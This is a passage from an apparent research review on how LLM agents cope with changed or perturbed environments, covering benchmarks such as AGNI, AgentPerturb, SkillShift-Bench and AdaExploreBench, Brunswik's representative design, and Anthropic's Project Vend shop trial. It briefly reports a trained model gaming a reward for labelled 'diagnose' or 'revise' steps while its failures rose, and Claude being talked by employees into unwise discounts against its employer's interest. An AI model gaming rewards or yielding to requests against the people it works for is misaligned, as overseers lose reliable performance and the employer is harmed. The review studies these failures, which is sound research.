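For GPT-5.5 this gives 97.0 × 0.225, or about 22 points, and the measured gap was 22.5. For Grok it gives 71.9 × 0.529, or about 38, and the measured gap was 36.4. The figures agree partly by definition, because an agent usually has to clear the obstacle to succeed. But the agreement also suggests that the changes did little harm in runs that cleared the obstacle.

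More reasoning helped two of the three models tested at several settings. Each cell gives pass@1 on the original Endless Terminals tasks, then on the changed ones.

| Reasoning effort | Kimi-2.6 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 → 65.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Low | 90.1 → 72.7 | 85.4 → 41.5 | 75.0 → 22.2 |
| Medium | 92.7 → 74.7 | 91.4 → 53.8 | 78.6 → 29.4 |
| High | 91.8 → 70.8 | 94.5 → 61.9 | 84.2 → 35.3 |

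GPT-5.4-mini gained 20 points on the changed tasks between low and high reasoning effort, twice as much as on the original ones. GPT-OSS-120B gained 13 points on the changed tasks, but the gap between its scores on the original and changed tasks only fell from 53 points to 49 because it also improved on the originals. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and had its largest gap, 21 points, at high effort. Even without reasoning, it did better on the changed tasks than GPT-5.4-mini did at high effort.

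### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on terminal tasks. They mainly used GRPO, in which the model attempts each task several times and learns from the attempts that did better than the others. A second method, ECHO, also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. Each training set had 8,000 tasks. In two sets, half the tasks were AGNI's changed versions, and the other half were either their originals ("paired") or the originals of different tasks ("unpaired"). The scores are for Endless Terminals tasks that were not in the training data.

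| Training | Original | Changed | Gap | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 | 80% |
| GRPO, original tasks only | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 | 80% |
| ECHO, original tasks only | 68.7 | 26.3 | 42.4 | 62% |
| GRPO, unpaired changed tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 51% |
| GRPO, paired changed tasks | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 51% |
| GRPO, paired, with labelled actions | 64.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 | 41% |

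Ordinary training widened the gap. With GRPO, the model had more successes to lose but lost the same share of them as before, and with ECHO it lost a smaller share. The wider gap therefore doesn't mean that training made the model more brittle. Replacing half of the ordinary tasks with changed ones improved performance on changed tasks much more than GRPO on ordinary tasks alone, with the same amount of training data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, also did better on changed tasks when trained on paired tasks (35.5%) than with ordinary GRPO training (24.6%).

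For the last row of the table, the model had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Labelling helped, but directly rewarding the labelled behaviour worked less well. One scheme gave credit for new fixes that followed a "diagnose" or "revise" label, and the labels became a good cue for the reward but not for a working solution. The model soon followed 88% of failures with such a label, up from 32%, but the share of its commands that failed rose from 17% to 41%, and its success rate on changed tasks fell to 25%.

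AGNI produced the changes for both training and testing, so the model may have learned what AGNI's changes tend to look like. TB-Lite's tasks come from a different source, but AGNI produced the changes to those too. The gains on TB-Lite were small. Success on its changed tasks rose from 2.7% with ordinary GRPO training to 5.0% with paired tasks.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested recovery only from single, curated changes in terminal tasks, which provides little evidence about several changes at once, very long tasks or open-ended use. They also acknowledge that using language models to build and judge the tests may introduce biases that their checks can't remove. For example, GPT-5.5 invented the changes and also rated 72% of them as clearly realistic or better.

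### Where the assumptions come from

AGNI derives its assumptions from successful runs and does not trace any of them to training data. Breaking an assumption shows that success depended on some condition, but not that the model had learned to expect it, just as a calculator's need for a charged battery doesn't show that it has learned anything about batteries.

It is still plausible that the agents had some expectation that /workspace was writable. They couldn't have learned this earlier in the run, because they start each changed task afresh and never see the original environment. They might have picked it up from manuals and forum posts in pretraining, from rewarded tasks in post-training, or from the instructions themselves, since a request to save a file somewhere suggests that saving it there is possible. Singh and colleagues describe the assumptions as reflecting "learned priors",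 but their method can't distinguish between these sources.

The training experiment shows that practice on changed environments alters how Qwen3-8B copes with them, but it also leaves open whether a lack of such practice created the original assumption. The trained model might check directories before writing to them, or it might write to them as before and recover better. Comparing its first few commands before and after training would help distinguish these possibilities.

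AGNI only partly tests the mismatch account. The researchers named each assumption before testing the seven models, so they were not explaining failures afterwards. But nobody measured how often each assumption held in training, and the method predicts only that scores will fall, not by how much.

### The first rule or the failure to replace it

An agent will pass the changed task if it checks whether /workspace is writable before using it, or if it tries to write there, sees the error and fixes the permissions. The adaptation gap arises only when an agent relies on the broken assumption and then fails to replace it, so we can't tell from the gap whether the initial reliance or the failure to recover is the problem.

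On the ecological view, the first rule is often sound. Suppose that directories like this one are writable in 99 environments out of 100. Over 100 tasks, checking first would add 100 commands, while writing without checking would add perhaps six, to repair the one failure. Skipping the check is therefore more efficient, as long as the agent notices the failure and recovers. It is much riskier where the failure is silent, as with the log files, because the agent will deliver a wrong count.

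Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, isolated the failure to replace a rule that had stopped working. Agents had three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group changed without notice after 15 turns and again later. An agent that had settled on the first group had learned the right rule, so any later failures came from not replacing it. The score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change.

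Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure, which is close to the best strategy for the card-sorting test. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but two weaker models hardly improved. The stronger models could evidently follow a switching rule that they had not adopted by themselves. But GPT-5.5's low initial score makes its performance look worse than it was, because an agent that splits its calls equally between the working group and another one after each of three changes scores only 0.5³, or about 0.13, even if it completes every task. GPT-5.5 completed about 90% of its turns or more in most conditions.

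People can also be slow to give up a rule that used to work. *The importance of learning when making inferences* explains this with Rieskamp and Otto's theory, in which people choose each strategy in proportion to its expectancy, a running total of what it has earned. If an old strategy has an expectancy of 190 and a new one has 10, a person will choose the new one only 5% of the time. Even if the old strategy stops earning anything, the new one needs 18 successes worth 10 each to catch up. A language model doesn't keep such a total in its parameters during use, so the theory is at most an analogy for its behaviour.

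Agents also fail to revise their assumptions when nobody has altered the environment. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures don't measure how often agents ignore such evidence in general, because the sample excludes runs in which an agent used the evidence and recovered. Newer models have related difficulties. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents gave identical assessments of their environment before and after a change in 36% of eligible episodes, and GPT-6-Luna did so in 66%.

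Models may learn, or fail to learn, the readiness to revise during training. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. In 98% of runs on AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks, GPT-OSS-120B saw the description of a command that would return the full solution, but it used the command in fewer than 1%. When agents passed over a solution, their written reasoning did not mention it, which makes it less likely that they deliberately refused to use it because it looked like a leaked answer.

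Engländer and colleagues then fine-tuned another model on different sets of tasks. On AppWorld, a version trained only on AppWorld tasks used the solution in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for a version trained on a broader set. The researchers suggest that tool results nearly always agree with the plan in the example runs used for fine-tuning, so a model learns to look for the expected result and carry on. If that is right, failing to revise is also a mismatch, because the rule of carrying on regardless would have high validity in training but fail in environments where the results contradict the plan.

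They tried to correct this by fine-tuning models on runs with curious first moves, runs in which files disappeared and came back, and runs that forced a recovery, but none of these made agents use the solutions more often. Singh and colleagues had more success by rewarding a model for completing changed tasks itself. Practising recovery may therefore teach more than imitating it, but the two groups used different models and measured different behaviour. A fair comparison would require training the same model each way and giving both versions the same test.

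## Perturbed, changing and representative test environments for agents

AGNI made a directory read-only, which breaks one assumption behind one successful run. A developer deploying an agent will also worry about broader problems, such as an outdated policy document, a redesigned website or a bad year for business, and researchers have built tests for all of these. Each test can detect a different way that a rule can stop fitting its environment, but none of the artificial tests shows how often that will happen in deployment.

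### Twelve kinds of faulty input

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, altered four kinds of information that an agent receives: the user's request, the written procedures for the task, the context carried over from earlier work, and the descriptions of the agent's tools. For each, they removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or introduced an error, which makes 12 kinds of fault. In a programming task, for example, they might remove the error report, add the history of an unrelated bug, or describe a tool wrongly. When they removed something, they let the agent recover it by asking a simulated user.

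Ten models attempted 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which involves many kinds of ordinary software. Each model tried each task once without a fault and once with each kind of fault. With faults, average scores fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. The table gives the scores of six models without and with faults.

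| Model | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 34.0 → 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 32.0 → 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 32.0 → 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 28.0 → 21.4 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 16.0 → 8.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 12.0 → 7.1 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score of the ten models on the original APEX-Agents tasks, but lost almost half of it on the modified versions. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max had the same score on the original tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max lost almost three times as much. The models that held up best on one benchmark did not reliably hold up best on the other.

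Chance probably explains some of this, because each original score comes from only 25 single attempts. Hunyuan-3-High passed four of the original Toolathlon tasks, and its score was 48% lower with faults. If it had passed three, the same score with faults would have been 31% lower.

Applying the same 12 faults across benchmarks helps to locate weaknesses. Xu and colleagues had complete results by type of fault for five models. On APEX-Agents, faults in the written procedures and irrelevant additions reduced these models' performance most. On Toolathlon, missing information in the user's request was by far the most harmful fault. Proceeding without asking questions suits a benchmark where every request is complete, and leaving out information exposes models that rely on this rule.

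Faults that cause no error message may be especially harmful. When Xu and colleagues gave Hunyuan-3-High a false description of a tool, its success rate fell by 21 percentage points, compared with 5 points when they removed a tool. They suggest that a missing tool is easy to notice, whereas a wrongly described one still runs. This agrees with what happened when Git marked a conflict as resolved, but the evidence is weak because each figure comes from only 19 tasks. The false description led to a net loss of four successes, and the missing tool to a loss of one.

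Xu and colleagues also read the reasoning in 30 runs where DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task it had passed without the fault. In 27 runs, the reasoning never mentioned that a value or conclusion might be wrong. Two runs contained a passing doubt, and in one the model identified a problem and gave up. None of the reasoning mentioned that someone might have altered the input. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a false value and carry it through to the final answer.

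The audit shows fairly clearly how these runs went wrong, but it covers only one model's failures. Nobody counted how often the model voiced doubts in runs where it recovered, so the audit can't show whether voicing doubts helps. It also explains little of the model's large loss on APEX-Agents, since only ten of the 30 failures came from that benchmark. If all 300 runs with faults were scored, ten complete failures could have lowered the average by about 3 points, but it fell by 41. Most of the loss was presumably in the partial credit that APEX-Agents awards for partly correct work.

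Success rates also don't capture all the damage from faults. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded despite a fault, it used 73% more tokens on average than when it succeeded without one. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs caused the increase.

### Skills learned on one version of a website

Nobody outside the companies knows which environment the ten models acquired their habits in. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) avoided this problem by studying skills, procedures that an agent saves from earlier runs and reuses. The agents learned skills on one version of each of three websites: GitLab for software projects, Magento for online shops and WordPress for publishing. They then attempted tasks on the same version and on another version or theme, where menus and page layouts had changed but every task was still possible.

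The paper also tested two other changes on both versions. One altered the pages' appearance and underlying structure, and the other added pop-up windows that blocked the agent's clicks. The paper calls the pop-ups an "execution shift", but they don't change what any button does, and an agent that closes them can continue as before.

Averaged over four methods of learning skills, success was 40.97% without the further changes, 35.23% with the altered appearance and 18.69% with pop-ups. The first figure already includes the move to the other version. Separating the two versions gives these averages:

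| Condition | Version where the agent learned its skills | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | 46.4% | 35.5% |
| Altered appearance | 41.1% | 29.4% |
| Pop-ups | 22.0% | 15.4% |

Moving to the other version lowered performance by about 11 points, twice as much as changing the appearance of the familiar version. Pop-ups lowered performance more than either change.

Two of the four methods, ASI and WALT, seldom called their skills, so their results don't show that the skills had stopped fitting their environment. ASI succeeded on 54% of tasks on the original version and 16% on the other version with pop-ups. With the other version and pop-ups, it called a skill only 0.05 times per task, so these calls can have caused at most one task in 20 to fail. It had called skills only 0.18 times per task on the original version, so doing without them can't explain the rest of the 38-point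 drop. Most of ASI's loss must come from the underlying agent's difficulty with the other version and the pop-ups.

Unsuitable skills could have done more harm in SkillWeaver, which called more than one skill per task in every condition. Its success fell from 35% to 10% between the same two conditions, although only about 5% of its calls failed outright in the second. The fourth method, AWM, gives the agent its saved procedures as written instructions, so there are no calls to count. To measure how much usefulness the skills themselves lost, researchers would need to test an agent without skills in the same six conditions.

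Chen and colleagues also tried a fix that left the saved skills unchanged. Before each step, it ranked the possible actions by whether the current page allowed them. This raised ASI's average success from 37.9% to 41.3%. The largest gain, from 26.7% to 33.2%, came when pop-ups appeared on the original version. Some failures therefore came from choosing an action that the page did not allow at that moment.

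### A downturn in the fourth year

When a website changes between tasks, the agent still starts fresh on each one. In a long job, conditions can change while the agent is working, and its earlier decisions determine how well prepared it is. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this by simulating 132 months at a lending company that starts with $15 million in cash.

The agent is the chief financial officer and takes one action each month. It can close the books, which gives it an accurate account of the company's finances. It can ask investors or lenders for money, or it can do nothing. A request is more likely to succeed in a good economy, and the money takes between one and six months to arrive. The run ends if the company runs out of cash. An agent that waits until it needs money will therefore tend to ask when a request is least likely to succeed.

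Only 16% of runs lasted the full 132 months, according to the paper, although the survival rates it lists for the eleven models average 19%. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned from good to bad. Two finance professionals tried the same simulation, and both survived. They raised money aggressively in the first 20 months and had more than $150 million in cash before the downturn.

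The agents' reserves were smaller but not negligible. Han and colleagues write that most agents stayed near the initial $15 million, but their results show average peaks of $39 million to $78 million for every model except Qwen3.5-9B, which reached $100 million. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months and raised less than $2 million on average. This inaction worked for several years, during which its company accumulated $39 million, but it eventually caused the company to fail.

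The good years may not have taught GPT-5.4 the rule, even though this looks like a textbook mismatch. In the run that Han and colleagues describe, the model examined the company at the start, relied on increasingly old information until month 27, and then stopped engaging with the task. It might have neglected the company in any economy. A second simulation without a downturn would show how many of the failures depended on the downturn.

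The best-performing model was also one of the smallest. Qwen3.5-9B survived four runs out of five, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B survived one. The smaller model closed the books in 28% of months and the larger one never did, which suggests that regular checking helped. But Claude Haiku 4.5 closed them almost as often, in 26% of months, and survived only one run in five. About five runs per model are too few to show what made the difference.

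A more basic limitation is that the wider economy follows the same path in every run. Random events inside the company vary, but the downturn always comes at the same time and with the same severity. The results therefore show how eleven models handled one downturn, and a different downturn might have favoured other models.

### Rules that the agent has to discover

The lending simulation at least explains what each action does. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) omitted some of this information in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, where agents play a grid game in which they must collect three keys and open a door. An agent sees only the 25 cells around it, and some of these may be displayed wrongly. The standard map contains only two visible keys, so the agent must get the third from a cell whose content or effect is hidden. For example, one type of cell may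 produce a key if the agent has plenty of energy, but becomes a hazard if the agent is low on energy and next to another hazard.

The game also changes as it goes on. Movement may become less reliable every 25 steps, the game moves the agent to another place every 50, and the agent's abilities change after 100. Looking further away or revealing hidden cells uses energy, so the game is a good test of rules about when to check. Most other tests barely penalize an agent for checking everything, so they can't be used to tell whether it checks too much.

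On the smallest grid, Gemini 3 Pro won 50% of its games, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each won 48%. On the largest grid, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest win rate, 38%. GPT-5 mini won only 34% of games on the smallest grid, but its wins took 23 steps on average, the fewest of any model. It spent more of its early steps looking around and revealing cells, which may have saved it steps later.

A win rate of 50% is hard to interpret, because luck partly determines whether a hidden cell produces a key, and the results include no score for the best possible player. The win rate is also a rather weak measure of adaptation. On the smallest grid, the four stronger models took between 23 and 43 steps on average to win, so a typical win came after at most one change in the world and well before the agent's own abilities changed. The instructions also warn agents that the world may change and that what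 they see may be wrong, which an agent at work would often have to realise by itself.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied one difficulty at a time and found some odd results. For example, GPT-5.2 won nearly all its games when the game moved it every ten steps. They suggest that being moved may help an agent explore. But each of these results comes from only five games per model, so a single game changes the win rate by 20 percentage points.

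### Useful information that agents pass over

A rule can also stop fitting its environment when the environment improves. Someone who uses take-the-best with an old list of cues will miss a new cue that is better than all of them. Tests that introduce faults cannot detect this kind of missed opportunity, and ordinary success rates don't show it either, because the agent may still finish the task in its usual way.

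Engländer and colleagues did test for it, by placing solutions in agents' environments. Besides AppWorld, they used Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix. The ranges below cover three models.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
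| SWE-Bench | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

A more explicit filename did not make the model use the solution more often. On SWE-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B used a file named "SOLUTION" in 8% of runs, and one labeled as the solution to this specific task, to be read first, in 7%.

The agents' tools made a larger difference. When Engländer and colleagues gave agents a file-editing tool, performance on SWE-Bench improved, but the agents became less likely to use a solution they had seen. This happened in all four combinations of model and agent software they tried. They suspect that agents with an editor start editing out of habit and examine their surroundings less. A developer who measured only success rates would have missed this drawback.

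Another language model read the reasoning from runs in which two models did not use an available solution, and found no sign that either suspected a trap. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the solution in about half of these runs but carried on with its own plan. When it was prompted by an added message to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant, its use of the solution rose from 37% to 53%.

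This test's weakness is its artificial setup. Real folders seldom contain a file with the complete answer, and ignoring one that seems to would do little harm to an agent's ordinary work. Engländer and colleagues argue that agents that miss such an obvious opportunity will also miss subtler ones. That is plausible, but agents may be better at using a helpful comment in a program or a recent email, which may look more like the information they expect to find.

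### From failure rates to expected failures

All these tests can show that a rule breaks under some condition. To find out how often it will break at work, a developer also needs to know how common each condition is:

chance of failure = sum over all conditions of (share of tasks with that condition × failure rate under it).

Suppose a developer is choosing between two agents. A test measures how often each fails on ordinary tasks, on tasks with missing information and on tasks where a tool is described incorrectly. The last two columns show how common each kind of task is in two offices. All the figures are invented.

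| Condition | Agent A fails | Agent B fails | Share in office 1 | Share in office 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 5% | 10% | 96% | 70% |
| Missing information | 60% | 30% | 3% | 28% |
| Wrongly described tool | 20% | 50% | 1% | 2% |

On a test that includes both faults equally often, both agents fail on 40% of the faulty tasks. In office 1, however, agent A does better, failing on 0.96 × 5 + 0.03 × 60 + 0.01 × 20 = 6.8% of all tasks, compared with 11.0% for agent B. In office 2, agent B does better, failing on 16.4% of tasks, compared with 20.7% for agent A.

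Xu and colleagues also give their 12 faults equal weight, so their average loss of 21.8% on APEX-Agents is not a forecast for any bank or law firm. A developer could reweight the results for each fault, but would have to get the weights from another source. If some failures do much more harm than others, the developer would also need to multiply each term by the harm a failure does. One wrongly approved refund, for example, may matter more than 20 badly formatted reports.

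### Brunswik's representative design

Egon Brunswik, who introduced the idea of ecological validity, raised the same problem in psychology in the 1940s. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) explains his objection to systematic design, in which an experimenter varies a few factors and makes every combination equally common. This separates causes, but it removes the natural relations between cues and may create situations that never occur outside the laboratory. If people's rules are adapted to those relations, the experiment may show how they behave in an environment they haven't adapted to.

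Brunswik wanted experimenters to sample situations as carefully as they sample people. In a study he published in 1944, an experimenter accompanied a student at intervals over four weeks, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. This produced 180 situations from her ordinary life. Brunswik accused his colleagues of a double standard for testing many people in a few situations and then generalising to all situations. The lending simulation can be criticised in the same way, because it tested eleven models in only one downturn.

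Research on overconfidence shows how much the choice of situations can matter. In a typical study, people decide which of two cities is larger and state how confident they are. In a 1991 experiment by Gigerenzer and two colleagues, people answered 52.9% of a selected set of general-knowledge questions correctly, but their average confidence was 66.7%. When the experimenters drew pairs of German cities at random, people got 71.7% right and their average confidence was 70.8%. According to Dhami and colleagues, a later review of 130 data sets also found that overconfidence was close to zero, on average, for representative questions, even after allowing for differences in difficulty.

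A selected set of questions can include too many for which a good cue points to the wrong answer. Someone who relies on that cue will look overconfident, although their confidence may match the cue's validity in the real environment. Testing agents only in misleading situations carries the same risk.

The evidence that representative design changes the rules people appear to use is weaker. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared judgements of realistic and unrealistic cases, some of which found differences and some of which did not. In one, livestock experts seemed to use nine to eleven cues to judge pigs described on paper with artificially combined features, but fewer than three to judge pigs in photographs. A developer who had seen only the first result would have misjudged the experts' rule. But the study used only eight photographs, too few for a statistical analysis to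 detect many cues even if the experts used them.

Even psychologists who admired Brunswik often found his method too demanding. Dhami and colleagues reviewed 74 studies in his tradition and found that 42 used invented cases. Of those, 79% combined the cues in the systematic way he had criticised.

The method should be easier to apply to agents. A company that already uses an agent can draw a random sample of the tasks people give it, copy the relevant files and software, and run a new agent on the copies. Missing information, outdated documents and pop-ups then appear in the test about as often as they do in the real work, and in their natural combinations.

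The company still has to decide what the sample should represent. Dhami and colleagues describe this as a theoretical problem that Brunswik never solved. Last year's tasks may not represent next year's, especially if people give the agent harder work once they trust it. The records also reflect the old agent's behaviour. If that agent always asked before deleting files, the records won't show what happens after an agent deletes the wrong ones.

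A random sample of tasks can also miss rare conditions. If a condition affects one task in 1,000, a random sample of 500 tasks has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of containing no example of it. An artificial test can include as many examples as needed, so the two methods work well together. A developer can estimate how common a fault is from a large set of records, create enough examples to measure how often the agent fails on it, and multiply the two rates to estimate how often the agent will fail because of that fault in use. This estimate is reliable only if the artificial fault is about as hard to notice and repair as the natural one.

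### A shop run by Claude

Models often pick up cues that they may be in a test, and an agent may respond to those cues in ways that it wouldn't on a real job. A field trial, in which the agent does real work for real people, removes many of these cues.

In *Project Vend*, which began in 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. The agent gave customers unwise discounts, and The Decoder reports that employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes, among other mistakes. Anthropic suggested that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to customers' requests.

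That explanation fits the ecological view well. In post-training, a person's request is usually a good cue to what the model should do, because the model is supposed to help the person making it. In a shop, the customer wants a lower price, while the owner wants a profit. The model can recognize a request as easily as before, but following it serves a different goal. The artificial tests above probably would not have revealed this, because nobody in them politely asks for something against the interests of the agent's employer.

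But Anthropic proposed this explanation only after seeing the failure. It could test the explanation by having versions of the model from before and after that training run the same shop and comparing the discounts they give, although an early version might be unable to run a shop.

Anthropic reports that the shop's loss-making weeks largely disappeared in a second phase, when the business expanded to New York and London. According to The Decoder, new models, better tools and more bureaucracy made it profitable, but people could still manipulate the agent, and without strict guidelines it was often too friendly. Anthropic changed the system repeatedly during this phase, so the improvement can't be credited to any one change. Stricter procedures may simply have limited the damage from a rule the model still followed.

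Field trials can also be unrepresentative. The first shop's customers worked for an AI company, and they probably tried harder to outwit the shopkeeper than most office workers would. The shop may therefore have lost more than it would have in an ordinary office, though its losses could be a fair guide to those of a shop that attracts people looking for weaknesses.

### What each design detects

| Design | What it detects | Main blind spot |
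|---|---|---|
| The same set of faults for every agent (Xu and colleagues) | Which kinds of faulty input an agent handles badly | Each fault is equally common, whatever its frequency at work |
| Skills moved to a changed website (Chen and colleagues) | Loss of success outside a known learning environment | Failures of the skills are mixed with failures of the underlying agent |
| A long run with a downturn (Han and colleagues) | Failure to prepare while conditions are good | Every run has the same downturn |
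| Hidden rules and unreliable observation (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka) | Too little or too much checking when checking is costly | Agents know that the world may change, and many games end before it changes much |
| Solutions placed in the environment (Engländer and colleagues) | Failure to use unexpected help | Such obvious help is rare in real work |
| Random samples of real tasks (Dhami and colleagues, on Brunswik) | How often a rule fails in a defined environment | Rare conditions, and conditions that have not occurred yet |
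| A field trial (Anthropic) | Failures that nobody thought to test for | One setting without a comparison, so causes remain uncertain |

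## Whether more reasoning or more varied training removes the dependence

On an optimistic view, mismatches between learned heuristics and their environment should fade as models reason better and train in more varied settings, because these models wouldn't need a rule fitted to each environment. A shortcut does harm only if it determines the final answer, and a model that reasons can treat it as a first guess, compare it with what happens next, and drop it when the two disagree. The model can also follow a general procedure, such as shifting letters back by a stated number to decode a message, which works for a shift of 12 even if the model has never seen one. Nearly every mismatch would then resemble the case of an agent that tries to write to a read-only directory, sees the error and restores write access, having lost a few seconds.

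Tests of agents give this view some support. GPT-5.5 handled most of AGNI's hidden changes, and more reasoning helped two of the three models that Singh and colleagues tested at several effort levels, although the third did best at medium effort. But Bogdan found that telling models to reason made most of them more likely to give definite answers to questions labelled undecidable.

### Rare tasks and improbable answers

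McCoy and colleagues gave part of their original test set to the September 2024 preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and found that the gap between common and rare tasks had nearly disappeared. GPT-4 had hardly ever formed an acronym correctly from the second letters of words, but o1 scored 99.9% on this task, compared with 100% for first letters.

With scores that high, no gap could show, so the group made two of the tasks harder. When o1 had to sort words that all began with the letter i, it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded less probable messages better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. The probability of the answer still mattered a great deal. In the cipher task, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

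In all four tasks where the group varied the probability of the answer, o1 also used more tokens before answering when the answer was improbable. It used far more for the rare cipher and the rare kind of acronym than for the common versions, even though its accuracy was almost the same. For the other three pairs of tasks, the token counts hardly differed. Some of the dependence on training had therefore shifted from accuracy to token use, where a user would notice it only as a slower or more expensive answer.

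McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The text of the reasoning may itself be biased towards probable words, or o1 may favour lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer. The researchers could not check either explanation because OpenAI disclosed only the length of the reasoning.

These results come from older models, and nobody seems to have published a repeat on a current one. A repeat would need harder test sets, because current models probably get nearly everything right on the old ones.

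### Effort in proportion to need

Reasoning can correct a shortcut only if the model reasons enough in the cases that need it. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) examined how models allocate their reasoning on a puzzle that works like a panel of switches and a lamp. Each trial shows which switches were on and whether the lamp lit. The model has to find the two switches that control the lamp by a known logical rule.

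Two natural methods are to test each pair of switches against all the trials, or to go through the trials and cross off the pairs each one rules out. The researchers gave 3,000 puzzles with 3 to 16 switches to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model, and to their non-reasoning counterparts. The models mostly tested pairs when there were few switches and moved towards crossing pairs off when there were more. Their output also grew longer as switches and trials were added. DeepSeek-R1 remained almost perfectly accurate, while the non-reasoning DeepSeek model got worse on rules where the lamp lights if exactly one of the two switches is on, or if both are in the same position.

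Hu and colleagues conclude that the models balance accuracy against effort without being rewarded for brevity. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because almost any method takes longer on a bigger puzzle and they did not calculate the least effort each puzzle required. The number of possible pairs and the number of trials were also poor predictors of which method the models used (pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 1 is a perfect fit).

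The Qwen models almost never crossed off pairs under the "exactly one" rule, supposedly because each trial rules out so little, but this explanation also looks doubtful. Six switches, for example, make 15 pairs, and a trial might have three switches on.

| Rule | Pairs left if the lamp lights | Pairs left if it stays dark | Average left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both switches on | 3 | 12 | 10.2 |
| Exactly one switch on | 9 | 6 | 7.8 |

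The average weights each outcome by how often it occurs when all pairs are equally likely. In this example, a trial rules out more pairs on average under the "exactly one" rule. Keeping track of the eliminated pairs may still be harder under that rule, because it leaves a scattered list of pairs to remember, whereas a lit lamp under the "both on" rule eliminates whole switches.

Some evidence suggests that models also reason more when the answer is uncertain. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), models wrote longer reasoning about likelihoods on which people disagreed more, with a correlation of up to 0.50. But a mismatch between a heuristic and its environment may not make a problem look difficult or uncertain. When Git reported a conflict as "resolved", for example, the message gave no sign that more thought was needed.

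### Noticing that a rule has changed

*AdaExploreBench* tests more recent models on this last point. An agent sees cases described by numbers, in settings such as finance and healthcare, and chooses one of four actions for each. A hidden rule determines which action is best. Some rules add up the evidence, and others go through it in order of priority, much as take-the-best does. The agent can invent cases and see how well each action would work. At some point, without warning, one of the relevant numbers stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third reverses its effect.

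On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67, GPT-6 Sol 62 and GPT-6 Luna 35. Six of the eight models had learned enough for the change to hurt them. They lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch of cases after the change and were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level in the last two batches. They also tended to keep old beliefs about the numbers that still mattered. An agent identified the replacement but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, and identified the reversal but missed the replacement in only 4.1%.

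When the researchers required agents to test cases before every batch, the average number of different cases tested rose from 34 to 54, but scores fell by 2 points. The researchers suspect that the agents chose uninformative cases, although they did not measure this directly.

The benchmark makes recovery harder than it would be in many jobs because it hides past cases and the agent's own choices. Leaving them visible raised scores by 9.4 points on average. GPT-6 Sol scored about the same overall when the rule never changed, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting loss after the change. Perhaps it explored less when nothing went wrong. Even so, models released in 2026 often failed to revise a rule they had recently worked out themselves.

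### Imitation, reinforcement and changed tools

If reasoning at the time of use is not enough, training might help. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two common ways of training an agent, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in a setting they call OpenAgent. The two methods were imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce example runs, and reinforcement, in which it makes its own attempts and receives a reward for correct answers.

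The agent answered questions about places in Beijing by combining 12 tools. For example, one tool turns a phone number into a name, and another turns a name into coordinates. Random strings replaced the real names and numbers, so the model could not answer from memory. Each version trained on 6,050 examples and then answered 880 test questions under a range of changes. The rows for an empty result and a redirection are averages over three tools.

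| Change during the test | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Tool results in a different format | 82.2% | 90.5% |
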